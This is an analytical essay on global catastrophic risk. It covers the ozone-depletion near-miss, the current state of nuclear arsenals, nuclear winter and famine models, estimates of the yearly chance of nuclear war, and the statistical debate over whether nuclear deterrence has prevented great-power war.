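Substitutes and treaties help only if someone notices the harm in time. The harm from gas attacks was obvious at once, but companies sold CFCs for over 40 years before anyone suspected a problem, and another decade passed before researchers reported the ozone hole. Paul Crutzen, who shared the Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland for work on ozone, argues in *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (1995) that the delay could easily have been disastrous. If industry had built its products around bromine instead of chlorine, he writes, there would have been a severe ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before chemists had the knowledge or instruments to explain it.

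Atom for atom, bromine destroys roughly 60 times as much ozone as chlorine. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is held in stable compounds, which release it in large amounts only when polar clouds are present, whereas sunlight breaks up the equivalent bromine compounds almost anywhere. Researchers had measured ozone from the ground since the 1920s, so they would have noticed a decline. Finding the cause would have been harder, because James Lovelock only invented his detector for trace gases in the late 1950s, and until 1974 nobody had published the idea that products containing chlorine or bromine could harm the ozone layer.

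Crutzen's conclusion that humanity had been extremely lucky is a little too strong. Chlorine is far cheaper than bromine, because seawater contains about 300 times as much of it, and many bromine compounds break down before they reach the stratosphere. Industry did make some long-lived bromine compounds, the halons in fire extinguishers, but in much smaller amounts. Still, industry chose chlorine for its price and convenience, without considering ozone. If bromine had been cheap, or had worked better in refrigerators, the outcome could have been far worse without anyone being more careless.

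## How likely and how deadly a nuclear war could be

One night in March 1945, about 280 American bombers burned much of Tokyo and killed perhaps 100,000 people. That August, one bomber destroyed most of Hiroshima with a single bomb as powerful as about 15,000 tonnes of TNT (15 kilotons). The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of the year, well short of a mass-death event. The Second World War killed more than 60 million people over six years and took the effort of whole economies, but nuclear weapons eventually made it possible to kill as many in a day.

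The hydrogen bomb followed in the 1950s. The largest American test, in 1954, was a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Damage grows more slowly than explosive power (yield), because a blast spreads upward as well as outward:

area flattened ∝ yield^(2/3)

A bomb with a thousand times the yield flattens only about a hundred times the area, which is one reason countries later replaced their giant bombs with larger numbers of smaller ones.

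In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), the former Pentagon adviser Daniel Ellsberg recalls seeing the US military's 1961 estimate that its war plan would kill about 600 million people, many of them in neutral or allied countries downwind. That was about a fifth of humanity, so a global catastrophe was possible within 16 years of Hiroshima. The estimate did not include deaths from nuclear winter, which no one had yet thought of.

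### Arsenals after New START

The world's arsenals peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that nine countries had 12,187 at the start of 2026. Russia had 5,420, the United States 5,042 and China 620, and the other six had 1,105 between them. About 2,100 warheads are on high alert, ready for use at short notice.

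The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, to about 9,745, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). In *World nuclear forces*, SIPRI expects new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon, which would make the total rise too.

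The usable warheads would flatten about as much ground as 56,000 Hiroshima bombs, which is far more bombs than there are cities in the world. Pressenza reports that they have the explosive power of 135,000 Hiroshima bombs, but that figure overstates the damage they could do, because the area a warhead flattens grows only with the two-thirds power of its yield.

The number of nuclear warheads has fallen by 83% since 1986, but the danger has fallen by less. A few hundred warheads would be enough to hit the largest cities, and many of the rest would strike missile silos, bases, or places already hit. The cuts have made the worst possible war smaller, but there is no clear reason to think they made war less likely to start.

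New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side's deployed long-range warheads at 1,550 (RAND, 2026, *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe*). Russia offered to keep to the limits informally for a year, but the United States never formally replied. Russia then said it would respect the limits for as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). In late September the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

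On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement included no steps toward limits on arsenals. The statement also set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

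The end of New START matters more for the risk of an arms race than for the death toll of a war, since the 1,550 deployed warheads it allowed each side could already destroy both countries. The United States has about 1,930 warheads in reserve and could roughly double its deployed force without building any. Each government also now knows less about the other's arsenal, which makes it easier to assume the worst.

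### From burning cities to famine

A nuclear explosion's flash sets fires kilometers away, and its blast starts more by breaking gas lines and knocking over stoves. In a dense city these fires can merge into a firestorm, a huge fire whose rising column of hot air pulls in wind from all sides. This happened in Hiroshima but not in Nagasaki, with its hills and scattered buildings.

The climate effect depends mainly on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, the layer above the weather:

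soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel that becomes soot × share of soot that gets that high

Suppose 100 bombs each burn 13 square kilometers, about the area that burned at Hiroshima. If every square meter holds 300 kg of fuel, 1.6% of the fuel becomes soot, and 80% of the soot reaches the stratosphere, then 5 million tonnes of soot end up there. Halving the area burned per bomb, the fuel per square meter, or either percentage would halve the result, and nobody knows these four numbers very well.

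Soot can keep rising long after a fire has gone out, because sunlight heats the black particles and they warm the air around them. Once soot reaches the stratosphere, rain can't wash it out. Mills and colleagues (2014), in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, calculated that the amount of soot there would take 8.7 years to fall to 37% of its starting level. Earlier studies had estimated 4 to 6.5 years.

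Large wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 showed that the lofting is real, since their smoke rose into the stratosphere and circled the world for months. But they put up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 250 times less than in the example. The burning oil wells of Kuwait in 1991 are a warning against overconfidence. The astronomer Carl Sagan, one of the scientists who had developed the theory of nuclear winter, feared that their smoke would damage harvests across Asia. Most of it stayed low and soon washed out. (Those fires were separate plumes in a desert and never merged into a firestorm.)

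Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) modeled how soot from a nuclear war could cause famine, in a paper in *Nature Food*. They put six amounts of soot into a climate model, fed the resulting weather into crop and fishery models, and calculated how many people the remaining food could keep alive at the end of the second year.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used | Direct deaths | People left without food | Share of population |
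|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last describes a war between Russia and the United States and its allies. The widely quoted figures of over 2 billion and over 5 billion deaths come from these scenarios. In the last scenario, calorie production from the main crops falls by around 90% in the third and fourth years, and the world becomes colder than in the last ice age.

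In the famine estimates, all international food trade is assumed to stop and stored food to have run out. People are assumed to eat half of the grain that would have gone to livestock, and each country to give as many people as possible just enough to survive. Farmers are assumed not to switch to hardier crops. The assumption about trade matters most. If the world shared its food equally, wasted none and fed no crops to animals, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Export bans are likely after a nuclear war, but a complete end to trade for two years is close to the worst case.

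The modelled wars are also large. India and Pakistan have about 360 warheads between them, fewer than the 500 in the fifth row, and neither is known to have tested a weapon as powerful as 100 kilotons. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, considers it more likely that a country at war would use around half its arsenal than all of it. For India and Pakistan, half would be about 180 weapons. If these were Hiroshima-sized, the war would fall between the first two rows, and the same model would leave between 255 million and 926 million people without food. The 4,400 weapons in the last row are more than all nine nuclear-armed countries have deployed, and the largest war the National Academies propose for future studies uses 2,000. The figures of 2 and 5 billion are therefore better read as upper limits for present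 arsenals than as forecasts, although a war could easily come later, when arsenals are larger.

### The dispute over how much soot would rise

*Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018) reached a very different result for the smallest of these wars. Other groups had assumed that most of the soot would reach the upper atmosphere, but Reisner's group at Los Alamos simulated the fireball and the spreading fire in detail. In their simulation, only about 0.2 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere, instead of 5 million. The cooling was brief and mostly around the Arctic, and there was no nuclear winter.

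*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces the disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire. Reisner's group at Los Alamos modeled its target on a suburb of Atlanta, which has much less to burn than central Karachi or Mumbai. Alan Robock and other critics objected to this choice and to simulating only the first 40 minutes of the fire. The group replied in 2019 with heavier fuel loads and did not change its conclusion.

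Later work mostly suggests that both results can be right for different cities. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) modeled the same 100 weapons with a third set of tools. According to ZME Science's summary, simulated fires in dense city centers cooled the world by 1 to 1.5°C, while fires in suburbs had little or no effect. Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps found in 2022 that firestorm smoke can't reach the stratosphere without the heat released by condensing water vapor, so a simulation with dry air will keep the smoke too low.

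In their review, the National Academies ran no models of their own and did not endorse one existing model over the others. They found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and in how people would respond. Researchers have mapped the fuel in forests far better than the fuel in cities, and old city fires may be a poor guide to how modern concrete and steel buildings would burn. The National Academies recommended that several groups run the same scenarios and compare their results, as climate scientists have done for decades.

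A war between Russia and the United States could be close to a global catastrophe even if the Los Alamos group is right. Its figure for soot in the stratosphere is 25 times lower than the usual one. Dividing 150 million tonnes by 25 gives 6 million, slightly more than in the first row of the table. About 255 million people would then lack food and 360 million would be killed directly, together 9% of the population in the study. This estimate is crude because larger fires may loft a greater share of their soot. It also leaves out fallout and the loss of industries that make fertilizer and medicine for much of the world. The dispute over soot matters most for smaller wars, because there the amount of soot determines whether the famine would be worldwide.

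Recent models of nuclear war also include damage to the ozone layer. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, cite simulations in which 5 million tonnes of soot destroys about 40% of the world's ozone, up from 25% in earlier work. They estimate that the extra ultraviolet light would cause up to 75,000 skin cancer deaths over a century, far fewer than the famine would kill. After the largest war, skin cancer deaths would fall because the smoke would block so much sunlight. The effect of ultraviolet radiation on crops could matter much more, but nobody has yet worked it out.

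None of this work predicts human extinction. In the worst of Xia's scenarios, Australia still grows enough wheat to feed itself, and New Zealand suffers less than most countries. Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century at about 1 in 1,000, the same as his estimate for climate change.

### October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the closest the world is known to have come to nuclear war. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed missile sites that the Soviet Union was secretly building in Cuba. President Kennedy's military chiefs urged him to bomb the sites and then invade, but he ordered a naval blockade instead.

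On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American plane without permission from Moscow. Another American plane strayed over Siberia the same day, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear missiles. In the Atlantic, American ships dropped small practice charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it had a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer on board, the exhausted captain ordered the torpedo made ready, and Vasili Arkhipov, an officer of equal rank, helped talk him out of it. Others who were there have disputed parts of this story. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the Soviet missiles from Cuba. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

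Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "between one in three and even". His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, who took part in the same discussions over those two weeks, thought they were no higher than about 1 in 100. Bundy's figure looks too low because Kennedy didn't know that the Soviet forces in Cuba had around 100 short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. But Kennedy and Khrushchev were both looking hard for a way out, and each made concessions to get it, which suggests the risk was lower than it would otherwise seem.

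### Estimating the yearly chance

The simplest method multiplies how often dangerous crises occur by the chance that one ends in war:

yearly chance of nuclear war = crises per year × chance that a crisis leads to nuclear war

One crisis like Cuba in 81 years is a rate of about 1.2% a year. Multiplying that by Kennedy's odds of such a crisis leading to war gives a yearly chance of war between 0.4% and 0.6%. Bundy's odds give 0.012%, up to 50 times lower. Nearly all the uncertainty is in these odds, which have to be guessed. The crises can be counted, though people disagree about whether to include the Soviet–Chinese border fighting of 1969 or the four days of strikes between India and Pakistan in May 2025.

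In 2008, the cryptographer Martin Hellman split the second number into smaller steps. He counted three events in 50 years that could have set off a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, or 6% a year. He gave each a one-in-three chance of becoming such a crisis, then a 10–50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and another 10–50% chance of growing into full-scale war. Multiplying these gives a 0.02% to 0.5% chance of full-scale war each year.

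Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler (2013) estimated the yearly chance of nuclear war by mistake between Russia and the United States at about 0.02% to 7%. They covered only wars in which one side takes a false alarm, often from a computer, for a real attack. They used a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to find how a reactor or an aircraft could fail, which starts from the disaster and works back through what would have to go wrong. Probabilities multiply where several things must all happen, and roughly add where any one would be enough.

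Fault trees are good at showing which safeguards matter, but it is easy to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent when they are not. Officers who would dismiss a warning on a quiet day are much more likely to believe it during a crisis, when they also have less time to check it. Barrett and his co-authors therefore treated calm and tense periods separately. A broader model by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) sets out 14 ways a nuclear war could start and lists 60 historical incidents that might have led to one. It does not give an overall probability.

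Near misses are hard to interpret. Sixty incidents without a war could mean that the world has been very lucky, or that the safeguards work and most of the incidents were never close to starting one. An incident that three independent checks would have stopped is more reassuring than one that ended because a particular officer happened to be on board. Most published lists include both kinds, so the number of incidents on them is weak evidence of how likely a nuclear war is.

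Surveys ask people to weigh all of this for themselves. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 110 nuclear specialists about the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5%. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, said 1%. In an earlier tournament, held in 2022, the institute had asked about the death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Specialists said 8% and superforecasters 4%. Spreading each answer evenly over its period allows a comparison with the other methods:

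| Estimate | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Full-scale war growing out of a crisis like Cuba | 0.02–0.5% |
| Barrett and co-authors | US–Russian war after a false alarm | 0.02–7% |
| Specialists, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% |
| Specialists, 2022 | At least a tenth of humanity killed | 0.11% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | At least a tenth of humanity killed | 0.05% |

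One of the two groups of superforecasters gave 10 million deaths the same yearly chance as the other gave more than 800 million, although many wars would kill 10 million people but far fewer than 800 million. The groups only partly overlapped and answered at different times, but the match still suggests that the estimates are rough. Estimates also depend on the wording of the question. When the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed strategists for its 2025 forecast, 48% expected someone to use a nuclear weapon within ten years. A 50% chance over ten years would be almost 7% a year, but that includes the use of a single small weapon as well as a war.

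### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the yearly chance of nuclear war were a constant *h*, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would be e^(−81*h*), which falls below 5% when *h* is above 3.7%. At the 95% confidence level, the record therefore excludes the top of the range from the fault tree but none of the other estimates in the table. The record is also some evidence for lower estimates over higher ones, but much weaker evidence than most people would expect. Someone who initially thought yearly risks of 1% and 0.1% equally likely should now think the lower one about twice as likely as the higher.

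The risk has also not been constant. It was surely higher in October 1962 than in the mid-1990s, so even a perfect estimate of the average would be of little use for predicting next year's risk. If a war had killed most of humanity, few people would be left to study the record, so survivors will tend to find a reassuring record whatever the risk was. This problem is smaller for nuclear war than for extinction, because most nuclear wars would leave many people alive.

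These estimates seem to support a reasonable range of 0.05% to 0.5% per year for the chance of a war that kills at least 10 million people, or 5% to 39% over a century. The evidence is too weak to give a single figure with confidence.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear physics has also saved lives, mostly because nuclear power has replaced coal. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971, assuming fossil fuels would otherwise have produced the electricity. The Chernobyl explosion of 1986 killed about 30 people within months. A UN-backed review estimated that it would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed, and some estimates for all of Europe are in the tens of thousands. Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation from the Fukushima accident of 2011, but more than 2,000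 people died from the strain of evacuation and its aftermath. Even by the highest of these estimates, nuclear power has prevented many more deaths than it has caused. But air pollution is a chronic harm, and civilian nuclear technology has sometimes added to the risk of a sudden catastrophe. India made its first nuclear explosive, tested in 1974, with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research.

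## Whether nuclear deterrence has prevented great-power war

Nuclear weapons may also have saved tens of millions of people by making leaders too afraid to start another world war. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) gives middle estimates, taken from historians, of about 15 million deaths in the First World War and 73 million in the Second, with a range of 48 to 85 million for the Second. Since 1945 no great powers have fought each other directly on a large scale, unless one counts the American and Chinese armies in Korea. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called this the "long peace" in 1986. Researchers disagree about what caused it, and some doubt that it needs a causal explanation.

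### How a second strike deters

A country has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker's cities. A large arsenal doesn't guarantee this, because an enemy could destroy hundreds of bombers on a few airfields in an hour, while a single submarine hidden at sea could still retaliate. By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had missiles in submarines and hardened silos. Neither could then gain much by winning a war, because the losing side could still destroy the winner's cities.

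The threat can work even if retaliation is unlikely. A leader who weighs gains against losses will attack only if:

chance of no retaliation × gain from victory > chance of retaliation × loss from retaliation

If losing its main cities would be 100 times as bad for a country as victory would be good, a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to make attacking a bad bet.

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz took this reasoning further than most, arguing that the slow spread of nuclear weapons would make war less likely and that even weak states could build forces that would deter strong ones. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes his view that a minimal deterrent "deters as well as a maximal one." Governments have not acted as if they believed this. The US Defense Department predicted in 2022 that China would have about 1,500 warheads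 by 2035, according to *Just Like Yesterday New Critiques of the Nuclear Revolution* (2023).

Gaddis was more cautious and listed several causes of the long peace. He thought it helped that there were only two superpowers, that they depended little on each other's trade, and that spy satellites let each see that the other was not preparing to attack.

Deterrence works only if leaders want their country to survive and believe that the victim of an attack would both retaliate and know whom to blame. The weapons must also work whenever a leader orders their use and never without an order. These last two requirements conflict, because a faster launch procedure makes retaliation more certain but also makes a mistaken launch more likely.

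Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in a book they co-wrote, doubts that military organizations can meet these demands indefinitely. Armed forces run on routines that nobody has time to rethink in a crisis, and officers have reasons to hide mistakes. Sagan found several examples from the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and sounded the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them from taking off.

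Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Waltz and Sagan unfair, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. That is true if the question is whether deterrence is safe. Its net effect on lives depends partly on how often it fails and how often it prevents war. A system that fails once in several thousand years could still save lives on balance if it prevents a world war every century.

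### Smaller wars between nuclear powers

Deterrence could prevent large wars and still encourage small ones. Glenn Snyder described this possibility in 1965, and political scientists now call it the stability–instability paradox. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to fight a smaller war.

The 1999 Kargil conflict is the usual example of how nuclear weapons may encourage a limited war but also keep it limited. A year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops seized mountain positions on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. Roughly a thousand soldiers died as India drove the Pakistanis out. Pakistan might not have dared to seize the positions without nuclear weapons, but India kept its forces on its own side of the line, perhaps because Pakistan had those weapons.

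Since 2022, Russia's arsenal has probably both helped keep NATO's armies out of Ukraine, which lowered the chance of a much larger war, and made the invasion less dangerous for Russia. D’Ambruoso (2023), in *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence*, rejects the claim that the world is becoming safer for conventional war "beneath the nuclear umbrella." Nobody can be sure that a limited war between nuclear powers will stay limited, and that uncertainty discourages small wars too.

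### Whether great-power war was ending anyway

In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), Mueller argued that there would have been no third world war even without nuclear weapons. He reasoned that the winners of the Second World War were fairly satisfied with the result and that everyone remembered how destructive it had been. Soviet leaders, in his view, hoped to spread communism through revolutions and did not want to repeat the war with Germany. Mueller compared nuclear war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and another conventional world war to jumping from the fifth floor. The higher jump is more frightening, but people who enjoy life avoid both.

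One objection is that the First World War was also terrible, yet the Second began only 21 years later. Mueller replies that almost everyone in Europe except Hitler had learned from the first war by 1939, and that Hitler was unusually reckless and skillful. But if one such leader was enough to start a world war, fear of conventional war was not very reliable protection.

*Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, gives a reply to Mueller that seems stronger. It concedes that nobody can prove what would have happened without the bomb, but points out that nuclear weapons left no doubt about their effects. Leaders have often started wars because they expected a clever plan to bring quick victory, as Germany did in 1914. Such a plan is much less tempting if the enemy can destroy the attacker's cities even after losing every battle. Mueller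 is probably right that a third world war would have been less likely without nuclear weapons than people feared in 1950, but it is hard to believe that the weapons made no difference.

### What two centuries of wars show

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that war has declined along with most other kinds of violence. He gave more credit to trade, democracy and changing attitudes than to nuclear weapons. Statisticians have debated ever since whether the decline in war is real.

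War deaths have about as heavy a tail as deaths from epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a curve to 565 conflicts since the year 1, each with more than 3,000 deaths. On that curve, wars ten times as deadly are only about five times as rare. They capped the curve at the world's population. For wars with at least 145,000 deaths when scaled to the 2015 population, the capped curve gives an average of 37 million deaths, about twice the average in the record. Wars with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, or 35 years apart after adjusting the death tolls of older wars for population growth. A few decades without such a war are therefore weak evidence that they have become rarer.

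*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) restates a test that Clauset first published in 2018. He used the Correlates of War dataset, which lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and the number of soldiers killed in each. He generated many simulated histories by keeping the date of every war and drawing its size at random from the whole list, so that a war's chance of being large did not depend on its date. The real record has only five large wars (at least 26,625 battle deaths) between 1940 and 2003. In 62% of the simulated histories, some 64-year period was at least as peaceful.

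Clauset then extended the simulations to see how long the peace would have to last before fewer than 5% of them produced a record that calm. It would take about another 100 years if large wars kept starting once every 12.8 years, as they did from 1940 to 2003, and only a few decades less even if there were no large wars at all after 2003. His model also gives a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, or about one every 161 years. Clauset does not claim that nothing has changed, and in Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* he calls himself an optimist and says there is good evidence that democracy, alliances and trade reduce the risk of war.

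Bear Braumoeller was more pessimistic. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he found no long-term decline in how often wars start or how deadly they become. Excluding the world wars, the rate at which countries started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half, according to Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019). Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports his estimate that, if wars continue at 50 a century, there is a 13% chance that a war in the next 100 years will kill more than 1% of humanity in battle.

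Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used the same 95 wars and did find a change. They modeled wars of every size, whereas earlier researchers had concentrated on the largest, and searched for the year that best divided the record in two. That year was 1950, after which the typical war was smaller and the distribution of war sizes had a less heavy tail. They were far from certain about the date, and *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) lists 1939 and 1965 as other likely candidates.

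In an earlier analysis, published by the University of Oslo in 2018, Nils Lid Hjort found that the median war killed about 11,800 soldiers before 1945 and 5,300 afterwards. Among the 51 largest wars, those ten times as deadly were about a third as common before 1965 and less than an eighth as common after it. Hjort reports a p-value of 0.007 for this difference, but he chose 1965 because the contrast was greatest there, which makes the result look stronger than it is. A test that accounted for how he chose the year gave a p-value of 0.06.

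### Why the same wars support both readings

The answer depends heavily on which earlier period one compares the long peace with. Clauset's figures for large wars give the following:

| Period | Large wars | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | 10 years |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

There were five large wars in the 64 years after 1939. At the average rate for 1823–1939, the expected number is about ten, and the chance of five or fewer is about 5%. At the 1823–1913 rate, the expected number is about six, so five is unremarkable. The period since 1939 looks very peaceful compared with the era of the two world wars, but not compared with the 19th century.

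Researchers also set different burdens of proof. Clauset tests whether the historical record can rule out that the pattern of war stayed the same, and with so few large wars, almost no record could. Nygård and colleagues compare how well different descriptions fit the record, and one in which the pattern changed around 1950 fits somewhat better than one with no change. Both results can be right, because Clauset's test would probably miss a real improvement of moderate size. Its failure to rule out an unchanged pattern is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

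In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel measured how weak such tests are, using Project Mars, a newer list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. If wars above the median size had become 30% less frequent after 1950, their test would have had less than an even chance of detecting the change. Counting wars of all sizes together, they found a clear decline. At the earlier rate of 1.34 a year, about 82 wars would have occurred between 1951 and 2011, but 49 did.

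Comparing Project Mars with Correlates of War also shows how much the choice of data matters. For much of the 19th century, Correlates of War counts a war only if Britain or France recognized both sides as states. It therefore leaves out the American Civil War and the Taiping Rebellion, and lists no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. These omissions make the 19th century look more peaceful than it was and hide some of the later decline in war. But even Project Mars has only three wars before 1900 with more than 100,000 soldiers killed in action, compared with four after 1950.

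Another disagreement is whether to divide war deaths by world population. Doing so makes the decline much clearer and is the right way to measure one person's risk. Clauset objects that it assumes wars grow with population, so it will show a decline even if states are as warlike as ever. Better medicine also saves soldiers who would once have died of their wounds, so deaths can fall without any reduction in fighting.

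### The great powers and the nuclear pairs

The deterrence argument applies to countries with nuclear weapons, but the datasets mostly contain wars between countries without them, so most of this evidence does not test it directly. Between 1815 and 1945, great powers fought each other in six or seven wars, depending on whether Japan counts as a great power in 1904, or about one every 20 years. If wars had kept starting at random at that rate, the chance of none in the 73 years since the Korean armistice would be about 3%. This is stronger evidence of a change than the worldwide totals, but it is not conclusive. Four of those wars began within 17 years of each other, and such clusters make long gaps more common than the calculation assumes.

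The timing of the break does not establish its cause. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, just before the break that Nygård and colleagues found, and secure second-strike capabilities emerged around 1965, the alternative date. But Spagat and colleagues credit the Korean War, which they say taught both sides that trying to overturn the status quo brought heavy losses and that they could keep a war limited. NATO, founded in 1949, is another possible cause.

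Comparing pairs of countries should be a more direct test. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) uses yearly data on pairs of countries over more than a century to estimate how the odds of conflict changed when one or both had nuclear weapons, allowing for differences such as distance and military strength. War was far less likely when both had them, but smaller clashes were not, which fits the stability–instability paradox. When only one had them, clashes and war were both more likely.

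In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller (2015) pointed out that the earlier result implied that pairs of nuclear-armed states were 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. This effect is implausibly large, and it arises because ordinary regression breaks down when one group has no wars, so the estimate tends toward infinity. Using methods better suited to rare events, Bell and Miller found no significant difference between nuclear pairs and other pairs in wars or smaller clashes. Pairs with one nuclear power had more small clashes, but not more wars.

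Bell and Miller's criticism is convincing, but their result does not show that deterrence fails. Adding up every pair of nuclear-armed countries since 1949 gives fewer than 2,000 years of observation, and most of those years come from pairs such as Britain and France, which had no reason to fight. With so little data, the result depends heavily on whether Kargil counts as a war.

### The return of wars between states

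Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, largely accepted Braumoeller's statistics but saw a hopeful sign in the absence of war between states since 2003, apart from fighting between Russia and Ukraine. This was the longest such peace since before Napoleon. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine ended it less than two years later.

Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, eight of them between states. Both counts are the highest since its records began in 1946. In 2023, there were two conflicts between states. Organized violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, including 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) uses data from the same program and gives a total of more than 255,000. On either figure, about 3 in every 100,000 people worldwide died, compared with roughly 500 per 100,000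 in an average year of the Second World War, including deaths from hunger and disease.

These eight conflicts clearly weaken the idea that wars between states were dying out. They are weaker evidence against deterrence, because in most of them no more than one side had nuclear weapons. The exception, between India and Pakistan, ended after four days, but any clash between two nuclear-armed states is also a chance for deterrence to fail.

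### A break-even calculation

Deterrence reduces expected deaths only if the conventional wars it prevents would have killed more people than the nuclear wars it makes possible. Two formulas give the point where these cancel:

lives saved per year = deaths in a great war × (yearly chance without deterrence − yearly chance with it)

break-even chance of nuclear war = lives saved per year ÷ deaths in a nuclear war

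Suppose that a great conventional war kills 70 million people, and that deterrence cuts its yearly chance from 1 in 50 to 1 in 200. Deterrence then saves 70 million × 0.015, or 1.05 million expected lives a year. A nuclear war that kills 2 billion people cancels this if its yearly chance is about 1 in 1,900. For one that kills 5 billion, the figure is about 1 in 4,800. All these inputs are illustrative, and changing the chances of conventional war gives very different results:

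| Chance of a great war without deterrence | Chance with deterrence | Expected lives saved per year | Break-even if nuclear war kills 2 billion | Break-even if it kills 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 200 | 1,050,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 4,800 |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 | 700,000 | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 7,100 |
| 1 in 161 | 1 in 644 | 326,000 | 1 in 6,100 | 1 in 15,300 |
| 1 in 161 | 1 in 161 | 0 | none | none |

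If the yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills 2 billion people is 1 in 3,000, deterrence reduces expected deaths in the first row and increases them in the third. The last row follows Mueller's view that deterrence prevents nothing, so any risk of nuclear war only adds to expected deaths.

A starting chance of 1 in 50 a year is probably too high, because it implies an 87% chance of a war on the scale of the Second World War in any given century. The third row starts from Clauset's estimate of one such war every 161 years, but that rate may be too low, because his data include decades when deterrence may already have been working.

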